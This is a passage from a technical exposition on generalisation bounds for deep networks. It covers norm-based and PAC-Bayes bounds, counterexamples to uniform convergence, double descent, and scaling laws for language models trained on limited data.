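The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, without any adjustment to its training settings. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

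They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. Every hidden unit can use the same input weights, chosen as a direction along which all the inputs have different positions. The biases can then be set so that each unit switches on just before a different input. Each unit is off for all earlier inputs, so if the output weights are set in order, each can correct one label without disturbing those already fitted. This uses d shared input weights, n biases and n output weights. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, the total is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

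With weight decay, an ordinary form of regularisation, Inception and the MLPs still fitted the random labels perfectly, although AlexNet did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only a simple class of functions, the random labels would have caused high training error. A bound might still succeed by using properties of the particular trained network, since fitting random labels may take larger weights than fitting true ones.

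### Bounds based on the norms of the weights

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let F be the product of the Frobenius norms of all L weight matrices, and let X be the greatest Euclidean length of an input. For ReLU networks and losses that change no faster than the prediction, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound on the gap of order

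2^(L−1) F X / √n.

The bound does not depend on width, so it holds even for infinitely wide networks. The proof removes one layer at a time, and each hidden layer multiplies the bound by twice its norm.

Limiting the length of each unit's incoming weights separately, instead of the norm of the whole matrix, multiplies the bound by W^((L−1)/2), which is 512 for L = 4 and W = 64. Some growth with width is unavoidable in this case, because one can replace a unit with W identical copies and average them in the next layer with weights of 1/W. This leaves the function unchanged but reduces the length of the averaging unit's incoming weights from 1 to 1/√W. With enough copies in enough layers, networks with arbitrarily small norms can label any number of points.

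Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as √F, up to logarithmic factors. If every layer has norm 2, then F = 2^L, so the requirement grows exponentially with depth. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) could therefore improve only the explicit depth factor, which it reduced from 2^(L−1) to √L. For 20 layers, this lowers the factor from 524,288 to about 4.5. Under some additional assumptions, the paper's bounds do not depend explicitly on depth or width.

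Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the spectral norm sₖ of each matrix, its largest stretching factor. Let S be the product of these norms, and let bₖ be the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer k. The margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. The error rate on new data is then at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order

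X S ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2) log W / (γ√n),

leaving out further logarithms. One can also measure bₖ from a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weights, so that only the change during training counts.

The proof builds a cover by random sampling instead of rounding every weight. A matrix of limited norm is an average of matrices with a single non-zero entry each. Averaging k of these, drawn at random, approximates the original matrix with an expected error of order 1/√k, so about (norm/ε)² draws are enough for error ε. Describing each draw takes about log(2W²) nats. The entropy therefore depends on the network's size only through a logarithm and has the norms outside it, the reverse of the counting bound. It also grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

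Which bound is smallest depends on the weight matrices. The table assumes four 64-by-64 layers and X = γ = 1, and omits logarithms and other constants. Every matrix in it has spectral norm 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, while a rank-one matrix maps every vector onto a single line.

| Bound | Gap times √n, in order | Orthogonal layers | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|---|
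| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2^(L−1) F | 32,768 | 8 |
| Golowich and colleagues | √L F | 8,192 | 2 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | S (Σ (bₖ/sₖ)^(2/3))^(3/2) | 512 | at most 64 |
| Counting | LW | 256 | 256 |

Unlike a parameter count, these bounds can differ between a network trained on true labels and the same network trained on random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with each kind of label, without regularisation. The product of spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error, although it kept growing after that difference levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth. Margins scaled in this way were larger for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than for CIFAR10, and smallest for random labels. Weight decay had no visible effect on them.

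A stronger form of independence from size can require a very large number of examples. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, with no dependence on width. This result builds on one for linear predictors, which require about 2^(b²/ε²) examples for a norm limit b and an error ε, with a matching lower bound. With b = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^30 examples.

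A small norm also limits how much a network can gain from depth. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study a norm that, for ReLU networks, multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and sums these products over all paths. They prove that, with one input and a fixed limit on this norm, extra layers enlarge the class by at most a constant factor. The sawtooth function used to build efficient squaring networks has slopes that double with each layer, so its norm must grow at least as fast. Approximation theorems that rely on such rapid oscillation therefore require large norms, which weaken the norm-based bounds.

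### Norms and counting on the same network

If the example network's weights are restricted only to [−1, 1], its Frobenius norms can be as large as 25.3, 64, 64 and 8, with a product of about 829,000. With inputs of length up to √10 and every constant set to 1, the bound of Golowich and colleagues then requires about 2.7 × 10^15 examples for a gap of 0.1. The counting bound requires 10.7 million because the possible amplification appears inside a logarithm.

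The order reverses if training leaves the norms small. With a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer, F is 16 and the norm-based bound requires about one million examples. The two requirements are equal when F is about 52, which corresponds to a norm of about 2.7 per layer. A common random initialisation draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections. For this network, it gives F of about 2,000 before training, and the norm-based bound would require about 17 billion examples.

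Shrinking all the weights also shrinks the outputs and margins, so it does not help in classification. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore divides the product of squared Frobenius norms by the squared margin. Comparing the norms without this step would be meaningless, because the usual training loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, which drives the norms towards infinity.

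Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, calculated the sample size at which several bounds become informative. They trained fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Their baseline network had three hidden layers of 250 units. For each bound, they put the trained weights into its formula and increased the sample size n until the bound plus the training loss fell to 1.

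The two best bounds reached this point at very roughly 10^11 to 10^12 examples, although the measured gap between training and test error was below 0.02. Both bounds grow mainly with the size of the network. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was worse, and an older norm-based bound was so much worse that it was left off the plots, which extend to 10^33. The products of norms in these trained networks were large, and using a cover whose entropy grows like a power of 1/ε increases the bound further.

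The paper's own bound, the best of those compared, applies to networks with a little Gaussian noise added between layers. The noise blurs very small differences between signals, so the cover need not account for how later layers amplify them. The number of nats per parameter therefore depends on depth only through its logarithm and does not involve weight norms. Noise with a standard deviation of 10^(−240) was enough to make this bound tighter than the others. At that level the noise term alone contributes about 1,100 nats per parameter, so the other bounds were very loose.

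### Bounds that grow with the sample

Another problem with norm-based bounds is that the norms can increase with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on different amounts of MNIST data. They used stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

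| Quantity | Change with sample size n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | n |
| Two spectral-norm bounds on the gap | at least n^0.68 |

Ten times as much data cut the test error to 37% of its previous value but multiplied the two norm-based bounds, one of them by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, by nearly five. The parameter-counting bound, by contrast, falls as the sample size n grows. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this growth depends on how the network is trained.

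Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether uniform convergence, which bounds the generalisation gap for a whole class at once, could give a useful bound for some choice of class. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that indicate the label and a very large number D of others that contain only Gaussian noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the noise part of the weights is the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

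On a new example, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct label. With 1,000 training examples and D equal to ten million, the noise coordinates contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the classifier is almost always right. But on a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32, because the weights contain that example's noise vector. Reversing the signs of all its noise coordinates therefore gives a score of about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier mislabels the altered example.

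The training set with all its noise reversed has the same distribution as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small share of possible samples, but that share is too small to include one member of every such pair. The bound must therefore hold for some sample on which the classifier has an error of 1, although its expected error is near 0. This makes the bound close to 1 even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, and all of them have low expected error.

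A similar effect appeared in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified every moved point.

The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and expected loss in either direction. It does not cover purely one-sided bounds or training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. However, Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their theorem covers only particular constructed settings, although *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes it as proof that every uniform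 bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained predictor. If f is the trained predictor and g the substitute, then

R(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + Rₙ(g).

In the linear example, g could be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This g belongs to a small class, so uniform convergence controls the middle term. We must separately show that f and g have similar expected losses, which is easy here because the noise weights hardly affect predictions on new examples. For a deep network, the main difficulty is finding a suitable g.

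In another reply, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) restricts uniform convergence to predictors with zero error on the sample, and proves that this form can succeed in a linear regression problem where the usual form fails. The restriction also excludes the troublesome case above, because the classifier has an error of 1 on the reversed sample. For networks whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed, *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) finds that the usual bound over a norm ball grows like the square root of the number of training examples per input coordinate, and so becomes vacuous.

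### Counting rank, non-zero weights and active features

Between counting every parameter and measuring only norms, one can count the parameters that a trained network effectively uses. A W-by-W matrix of rank r is the product of a W-by-r and an r-by-W matrix, so about 2Wr numbers describe it instead of W². Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, accordingly prove a bound on the gap of order

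√(W r L² / n),

up to logarithms. Since P is of order W²L, the product WrL has replaced P. If the two square matrices of the example network had rank 5, the relevant count of its weights would fall from 8,896 to 1,984.

Trained matrices rarely have an exact low rank, but many of their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions) may be small. Ledent and colleagues therefore add up the singular values raised to a power p. When p is near 0, the sum is close to the rank, and larger values of p make the bound behave more like a norm-based one. The required number of examples depends on the product of spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p+2), which approaches 0 as p does. One can choose p separately for each layer after training.

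Weight decay gives some reason to expect low rank. A deep network without activation functions multiplies its input by a single matrix A. Ledent and colleagues recall a theorem that, with L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces A is L times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, this minimum is about 11.5 if A has a single nonzero singular value of 2, and 20 if it has two nonzero singular values of 1. Weight decay in a deep linear network therefore favours a low-rank A. Similar results for networks with activation functions hold only under specific conditions.

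Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use the same method for small weights. They split each matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they control through a norm. If most weights are exactly zero, the bound is of order √(Ls/n), where s is the number of non-zero weights. Earlier bounds for sparse networks also replaced P with s, but they required exact zeros. In the new bounds, small weights left by ordinary training can each count for less than a full parameter. In their experiments, these bounds depended less on the original architecture than older ones did for large networks.

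A network may also use only a few directions of its signals, even if its weight matrices have full rank. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives a bound in which each layer contributes its width multiplied by the effective rank of its incoming features on the data. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, most layers had an effective rank close to zero. The unconditional version of the theorem involves features on both the sample and the unknown distribution, so computing the bound from the training data alone requires a further condition. Li and Xu leave open when that condition holds.

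None of these bounds explains why training should find a suitable network. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, include training in the analysis. They use the smooth logistic activation and start from a fully connected network. Before training, they keep r randomly chosen incoming connections for each unit beyond the first hidden layer and delete the rest. The output weights start at zero, and the others at random values in fixed intervals.

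Gradient descent then runs until its step sizes add up to about 1, with no step larger than 1/n. The trained network reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor, although it has many more parameters than examples. The proof uses entropy bounds for networks with bounded weights, so it needs limits on the size of the weights and the total length of training rather than on P. The method is slow because a million examples require at least a million steps, each using the whole dataset. Kohler and colleagues tested it only on simulated data with one input variable.

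### Unequal prior weights

The union bound for a finite list gives every function the same share of the failure probability δ. One can instead give each function f a prior weight π(f), fixed before seeing the data, and a share δπ(f). If the weights add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ √( (log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With equal weights of 1/K, the first term is log K, as before. Unequal weights can make the bound small for some functions in a huge class, but larger for the others.

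Compression gives a natural choice of weights. If we fix a code in advance in which no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give a network that takes b bits to describe the weight 2^(−b). Its complexity is then b log 2, however many parameters it had before compression. If the example network could be compressed to 2,000 bits, the bound on the gap with 10,000 examples would be 0.26, compared with 3.3 when all 309,026 bits are counted. The bound applies to the compressed network, so we must also measure that network's training loss.

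PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinite classes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They compare a prior distribution over networks with a second distribution, the posterior, that training may choose after seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, a theorem that Leroux and colleagues trace to Catoni limits the posterior's average gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

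(KL + log(1/δ)) / λ + λ / (8n).

At the best λ this equals √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)), with KL in place of log K. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation τ for every weight, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2τ². For example, if training moves the weights a distance of 10 and noise with τ = 0.1 barely changes the training loss, KL is 5,000. With 60,000 examples, the bound on the gap is then about 0.2, whether the network has ten thousand parameters or ten million. The bound is smaller if the training loss stays low under more noise, because τ can then be larger.

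Li and Xu work with a single trained network and measure its complexity by the total prior probability of the networks close to it. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the networks whose weights all lie within h of given values have a probability of about h^P, so the complexity is P log(1/h). The worst-case perturbation lemma requires h to be about 10^(−10) for the example network, which gives 206,000 nats, nearly the same as the direct count. If a particular trained network tolerated changes of 0.1 in every weight, its complexity would be only 20,900 nats, and the bound for 100,000 examples would fall from about 1 to 0.32, ignoring constants.

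### Values for trained networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. They searched for the posterior over weights that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee therefore applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that posterior for each prediction, not to the network that ordinary training returns.

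Later work extended such bounds to convolutional networks with up to 20 layers on MNIST and CIFAR10, and then to language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that most of these results also hold only for altered networks. For example, one well-known bound for LLaMA2 applies to a version with 2-bit weights and may not hold for the original model.

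A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss in bits is zero if it gives the correct token a probability of 1. A bound on the loss is vacuous if it is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal signals, rather than the number of weights. The paper reports the following values, in bits per token.

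| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound becomes informative at about 55,000 calibration examples for GPT-2 Small and 28,000 for Gemma-2B, the larger model. The MNIST bounds needed far more examples to become informative, but the guarantees for the language models are weak. The guaranteed loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among 29,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about 50,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary. The measured loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing among 165 tokens.

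Parameter count still appears in some of these results. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss across tokens, and the drop in accuracy from quantising the weights. If developers divide their computing budget to minimise the loss, the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant as models grow. The other two quantities fall, so the bound on the gap can improve even though P and n rise together.

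When a method adjusts only a small part of a system, the complexity term can count that part alone. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers searching for the best prompt, or instruction text, for a fixed language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of 20 tokens has a complexity of 216 nats under equal weights. For 100 examples, the bound on the generalisation gap is then 1.04, which is vacuous. A prior that favours natural text might give a sensible prompt a complexity of 2 nats per token, which would lower the bound to 0.45. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks informative bounds for language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

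## Larger networks on a fixed dataset

Under the balance formula, a network trained on a fixed dataset should be enlarged only until its estimation error matches its approximation error. Experiments with image classifiers and language models only partly support this. Error often rises with size, but it can fall again as the network grows further, and suitable regularisation can prevent much of the rise.

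### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, compared models of increasing size trained on the same data. The error on new data first follows a U shape, falling while the model is too small and rising as it starts to fit noise. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond the threshold the error falls again and may end below its earlier minimum.

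This pattern is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that Belkin and colleagues found it in two-layer networks, random forests and models with fixed random features, and that Opper had described similar behaviour decades earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a typical experiment, which trains ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR10 for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong.

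Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples with P independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights, and if several choices fit the data exactly, we take the shortest weight vector. The noise then adds an expected error of

σ² P / (n − P − 1) for P < n − 1, and σ² n / (P − n − 1) for P > n + 1.

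With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, this gives the following values.

| Parameters P | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 9.1 | 110 | 111 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When P is close to n, there is hardly any choice among the weight vectors that fit the data. Some combinations of inputs barely vary within the sample, so fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. When P is much larger than n, many weight vectors fit exactly, and the shortest one spreads the fitted noise thinly across its entries. But it also underestimates the true weights, so the total error falls below the first minimum only if the additional parameters help to represent the target.

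The same formula implies that more data can increase the error. For 1,000 inputs, a true weight vector of norm 1 and σ² = 0.25, the expected excess error rises from about 0.75 with 500 examples to about 2.4 with 900, because 900 is closer to the threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect, which Nakkiran and colleagues had also observed in deep networks.

The peak depends on the data and the training method. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that label noise makes the peak higher and moves it towards larger networks, but that some tasks and models have no peak. Stopping training early weakens the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why studies of large language models and vision transformers generally do not find double descent.

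### What the second descent means for an upper bound

Double descent is consistent with the counting bound, because the true gap can fall while an upper bound on it rises. Choosing a network size by minimising an upper bound on the error works only if the bound and the error change with size in roughly the same way, and beyond the interpolation threshold they may move in opposite directions.

If the depth and the weight bound stay the same, every narrow network also belongs to the wider class, with the extra weights set to zero. The wider class therefore includes the networks at the error peak, which fit the training data but do badly on new data. A bound on the gap for the whole class has to cover these networks, so it cannot fall as the class grows, even with a tighter count. The least-squares theorems have the same limitation because they apply to every network with the lowest possible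 training loss. A narrow network that fits the training data perfectly but does badly on new data is still a minimiser in every wider class.

The second descent therefore depends on which of the many minimisers training finds. A bound can reproduce this fall in test error only if it uses some property of the network found. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites PAC-Bayes bounds that reproduce it. They can do this because larger models in the second descent reach a similar training loss but can be more compressible.

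Yu (2025), in *Path Regularization*, restricts the choice of minimiser explicitly by adding to the training loss a penalty on a path norm much like the one Nakhleh and Nowak study. Yu bounds the error separately for networks with few and with many parameters, and the upper bound shows double descent. For squared loss and ReLU networks, the bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case order. Yu considers it highly possible that the theory reveals the true mechanism behind double descent, but the shape of an upper bound does not prove that the error itself descends a second time, just as it did not prove overfitting.

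### Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

Text suitable for training is growing much more slowly than computing power, so several recent experiments hold the text fixed and vary the model. The models are transformers, which combine MLP layers with attention layers that pass information between positions in the text. The MLP theorems do not cover transformers, and neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, but the experiments can still test whether error grows with P when n is fixed.

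In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was about 3.75 nats per token. This looks like the overfitting that the balance formula implies, although the largest model also had 16 layers while the 600-million-parameter model had 24, which may have contributed.

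The result changed when Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay as well.

| Parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a setting of 3.2 shrinks each weight by 0.32% per training step, compared with 0.01% for the usual 0.1. With this tuning, the loss fell at every increase in size. It closely followed the curve

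3.43 + 0.05 / P^1.02, with P in billions.

The largest model's loss was already within about 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so a larger model could lower it only slightly. Tuning has to be repeated at each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best weight decay at all sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with only 100 million tokens. All values are losses in nats per token.

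| Training method | 72 million | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Several epochs, weight decay 0.1 | – | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 | – |
| Several epochs, tuned weight decay | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| The same, with masked inputs | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

With tuned weight decay, increasing model size still improved performance at 14 parameters per token. The runs in the last row add a second loss on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, and this extra regularisation helped the large models most. In the first row, the largest model probably does worst because of optimisation error. The single pass takes only about 380 training steps and uses each token once, so memorising the text cannot explain the result.

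With weaker regularisation, the loss again rises beyond some model size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models without weight decay or dropout. They estimate from a fit to models with 23 to 361 million parameters that the loss is lowest at 164 million parameters for 500 million distinct tokens, and at 297 million for a billion. Doubling the data thus raises the estimated best size by a factor of 1.8. P also grows more slowly than n in the balance formula, but two fitted minima are too few to establish an exponent. They add that much larger models, outside the range of the fit, might improve the loss again if trained for few epochs.

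Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, compared two strengths of weight decay. For each computing budget, they used a fitted law to choose the model size and the number of epochs, then trained that model. The values below are for 250 million distinct tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Computing budget (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
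|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million, 6 epochs | 23.4 | 350 million, 6 epochs | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 epochs | 22.9 | 550 million, 6 epochs | 21.7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 epochs | 23.1 | 1 billion, 6 epochs | 20.3 |

With weak weight decay, doubling the budget from 5 × 10¹⁸ did not lower the perplexity, even though the model was four times as large. With strong weight decay, the perplexity kept falling. However, strong weight decay raises the loss when the model sees each token only once.

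Training several networks is also a better use of extra parameters than enlarging one. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of separately trained models with 300 million parameters each. Three of them together, with 900 million parameters, had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size. If both the number of models and their size grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17.

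They then used eight such models to generate new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of that size. A network of this size can therefore represent a much better predictor than ordinary training produces. Approximation error explains none of the difference in loss, and probably little of the improvement that Kim and colleagues got from larger networks.

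### The fitted law and the theoretical sum

The best-known scaling law for language models is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. It has the same three parts as the theoretical bound for squared loss:

fitted law: E + A / P^a + D / n^b

theoretical sum: R(f\*) + A′ / P^(2β/d) + C P / n.

Here E, A, D, a and b are fitted numbers, A′ and C are constants from the theory, and R(f\*) is the loss of the best possible predictor. Lovelace and colleagues describe the law's three terms as the loss that nothing can remove, the loss added by a model that is too small, and the loss added by too little data. When n is fixed, the law's last term is constant, so a larger model always lowers the loss. But in the theoretical sum, the last term grows in proportion to P.

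Part of the difference comes from how the models were trained. The Chinchilla law describes a single pass over fresh text, so the loss on each new batch is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and memorising earlier batches does not lower it. In a single pass, the term D/n^b also mixes the effects of seeing little data and taking few training steps. The theoretical term instead describes a network that minimises the loss on a stored sample. The absence of P from D/n^b is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model trains on the same data repeatedly.

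When the data do repeat, a term in P/n appears. For r epochs over n distinct tokens, the simplest law of Lovelace and colleagues is

E + A / P^a + D / (rn)^b + c (r − 1) P / n.

They fitted it and more flexible versions to hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters. Chai and Xiong independently found that repetition costs about

0.02 × ( (r − 1) P / n )^1.07

bits per byte of text, compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens. Doubling the model slightly more than doubles this cost. So the shape of the theoretical term is realistic for weakly regularised training on repeated data.

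The least-squares bound is far larger than the increase in loss given by Chai and Xiong's formula. For two epochs over one token per parameter, the formula gives an increase of 0.02. At one example per parameter, the bound with Schmidt-Hieber's constants gives about 1,700 for the example network. The two numbers refer to different losses, and the bound covers the whole estimation error, but neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of about 85,000.

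The coefficient c also changes with the training method. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut c by about 70% without changing the number of parameters. The parameter count cannot reflect this drop, and a bound on the weights reflects it only weakly, through a logarithm. Norm-based bounds respond more strongly to smaller weights, which is an advantage here, though nobody has shown that they give the right coefficient.

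When the weight decay is tuned for each size, the rise with P disappears over the range that Kim and colleagues tested. They connect this with theory for linear regression, where optimal regularisation removes the double-descent peak and makes the error fall steadily with size. In practice, then, one can adjust the amount of regularisation instead of using the balance formula to set the number of parameters.

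The additive law is wrong in another respect. It implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount for every model size, but Xu and colleagues found that large models gain more. They therefore combined the two terms:

0.306 + ( 39.3 / P^0.796 + 92.4 / n^0.697 )^0.179, with P and n in billions.

On held-out runs with 400 million tokens, the typical error of such a combined law was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. According to the formula, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 for the model with 72 million parameters and by 0.44 for the one with 1.4 billion, which is 1.7 times as much. In the theoretical sum, larger models also gain more from extra data. But the larger model has 20 times as many parameters, so a term proportional to P/n would make its reduction in estimation error 20 times as large.

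For 100 million tokens, the combined formula gives a loss of 3.34 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3.30 for an infinitely large model. Doubling the text instead of enlarging the model lowers the loss to about 3.10.

The fitted exponents may not depend on the target alone. If each exponent equals 2β/d, the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for P would imply a much rougher target, or one with more inputs, than the exponent of 1.02 from Kim and colleagues. But both studies concern the same kind of text prediction, so at least one exponent must reflect the training method as well as the target. Zhao argues more generally that a scaling law may summarise measurements without giving a complete causal mechanism.

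### Pretrained backbones

Many practical systems start from a backbone, a large network already trained on other data. For a new task, developers add a small output part, called a head, and train only the head on their labelled examples. The number of parameters fitted to the labels is then much smaller than the number in the whole network.

A frozen backbone is a fixed function that turns each input into a list of features. The generalisation bound covers only the head, provided that the backbone's training did not use the labelled examples. A backbone of constant width W and depth L has about W²L parameters but outputs only W features, so a linear head has W + 1 parameters per output. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the backbone and doubles the number in the head, while adding layers to the backbone does not change the size of the head.

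Low-rank tuning lies between freezing the backbone and training all of it. It keeps each pretrained matrix fixed and adds a trainable matrix of low rank r, so training adjusts 2Wr numbers per matrix instead of W².

The table shows the finite-class bound applied to the error rate of an example network, which has a backbone with 24 layers of 1,024 units and a binary classification head. The calculation assumes 256 possible values for each trainable parameter and ignores the confidence term.

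| What training changes | Parameters counted | Bound on the gap, 10,000 examples | Examples for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1,025 | 0.53 | 284,000 |
| Head and updates of rank 4 | 197,633 | 7.4 | 55 million |
| Everything | 25.2 million | 84 | 7.0 billion |

Only the first bound is non-vacuous at 10,000 examples. But freezing the backbone fixes the features, which determine the approximation error. If the backbone gives a cat and a dog almost the same features, no head with moderate weights can separate them. Low-rank tuning can correct some of these failures, and full tuning can correct more.

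A larger frozen backbone often has better features, but also more of them. Suppose a small backbone has 512 features and an approximation error of 0.10, and a large one has 1,024 features and an approximation error of 0.05. Suppose also that σ² is 0.25 and that the features behave like the Gaussian inputs of the regression example, so the approximation error acts as additional noise. The expected excess errors of a linear head are then as follows.

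| Labelled examples | Small backbone | Large backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

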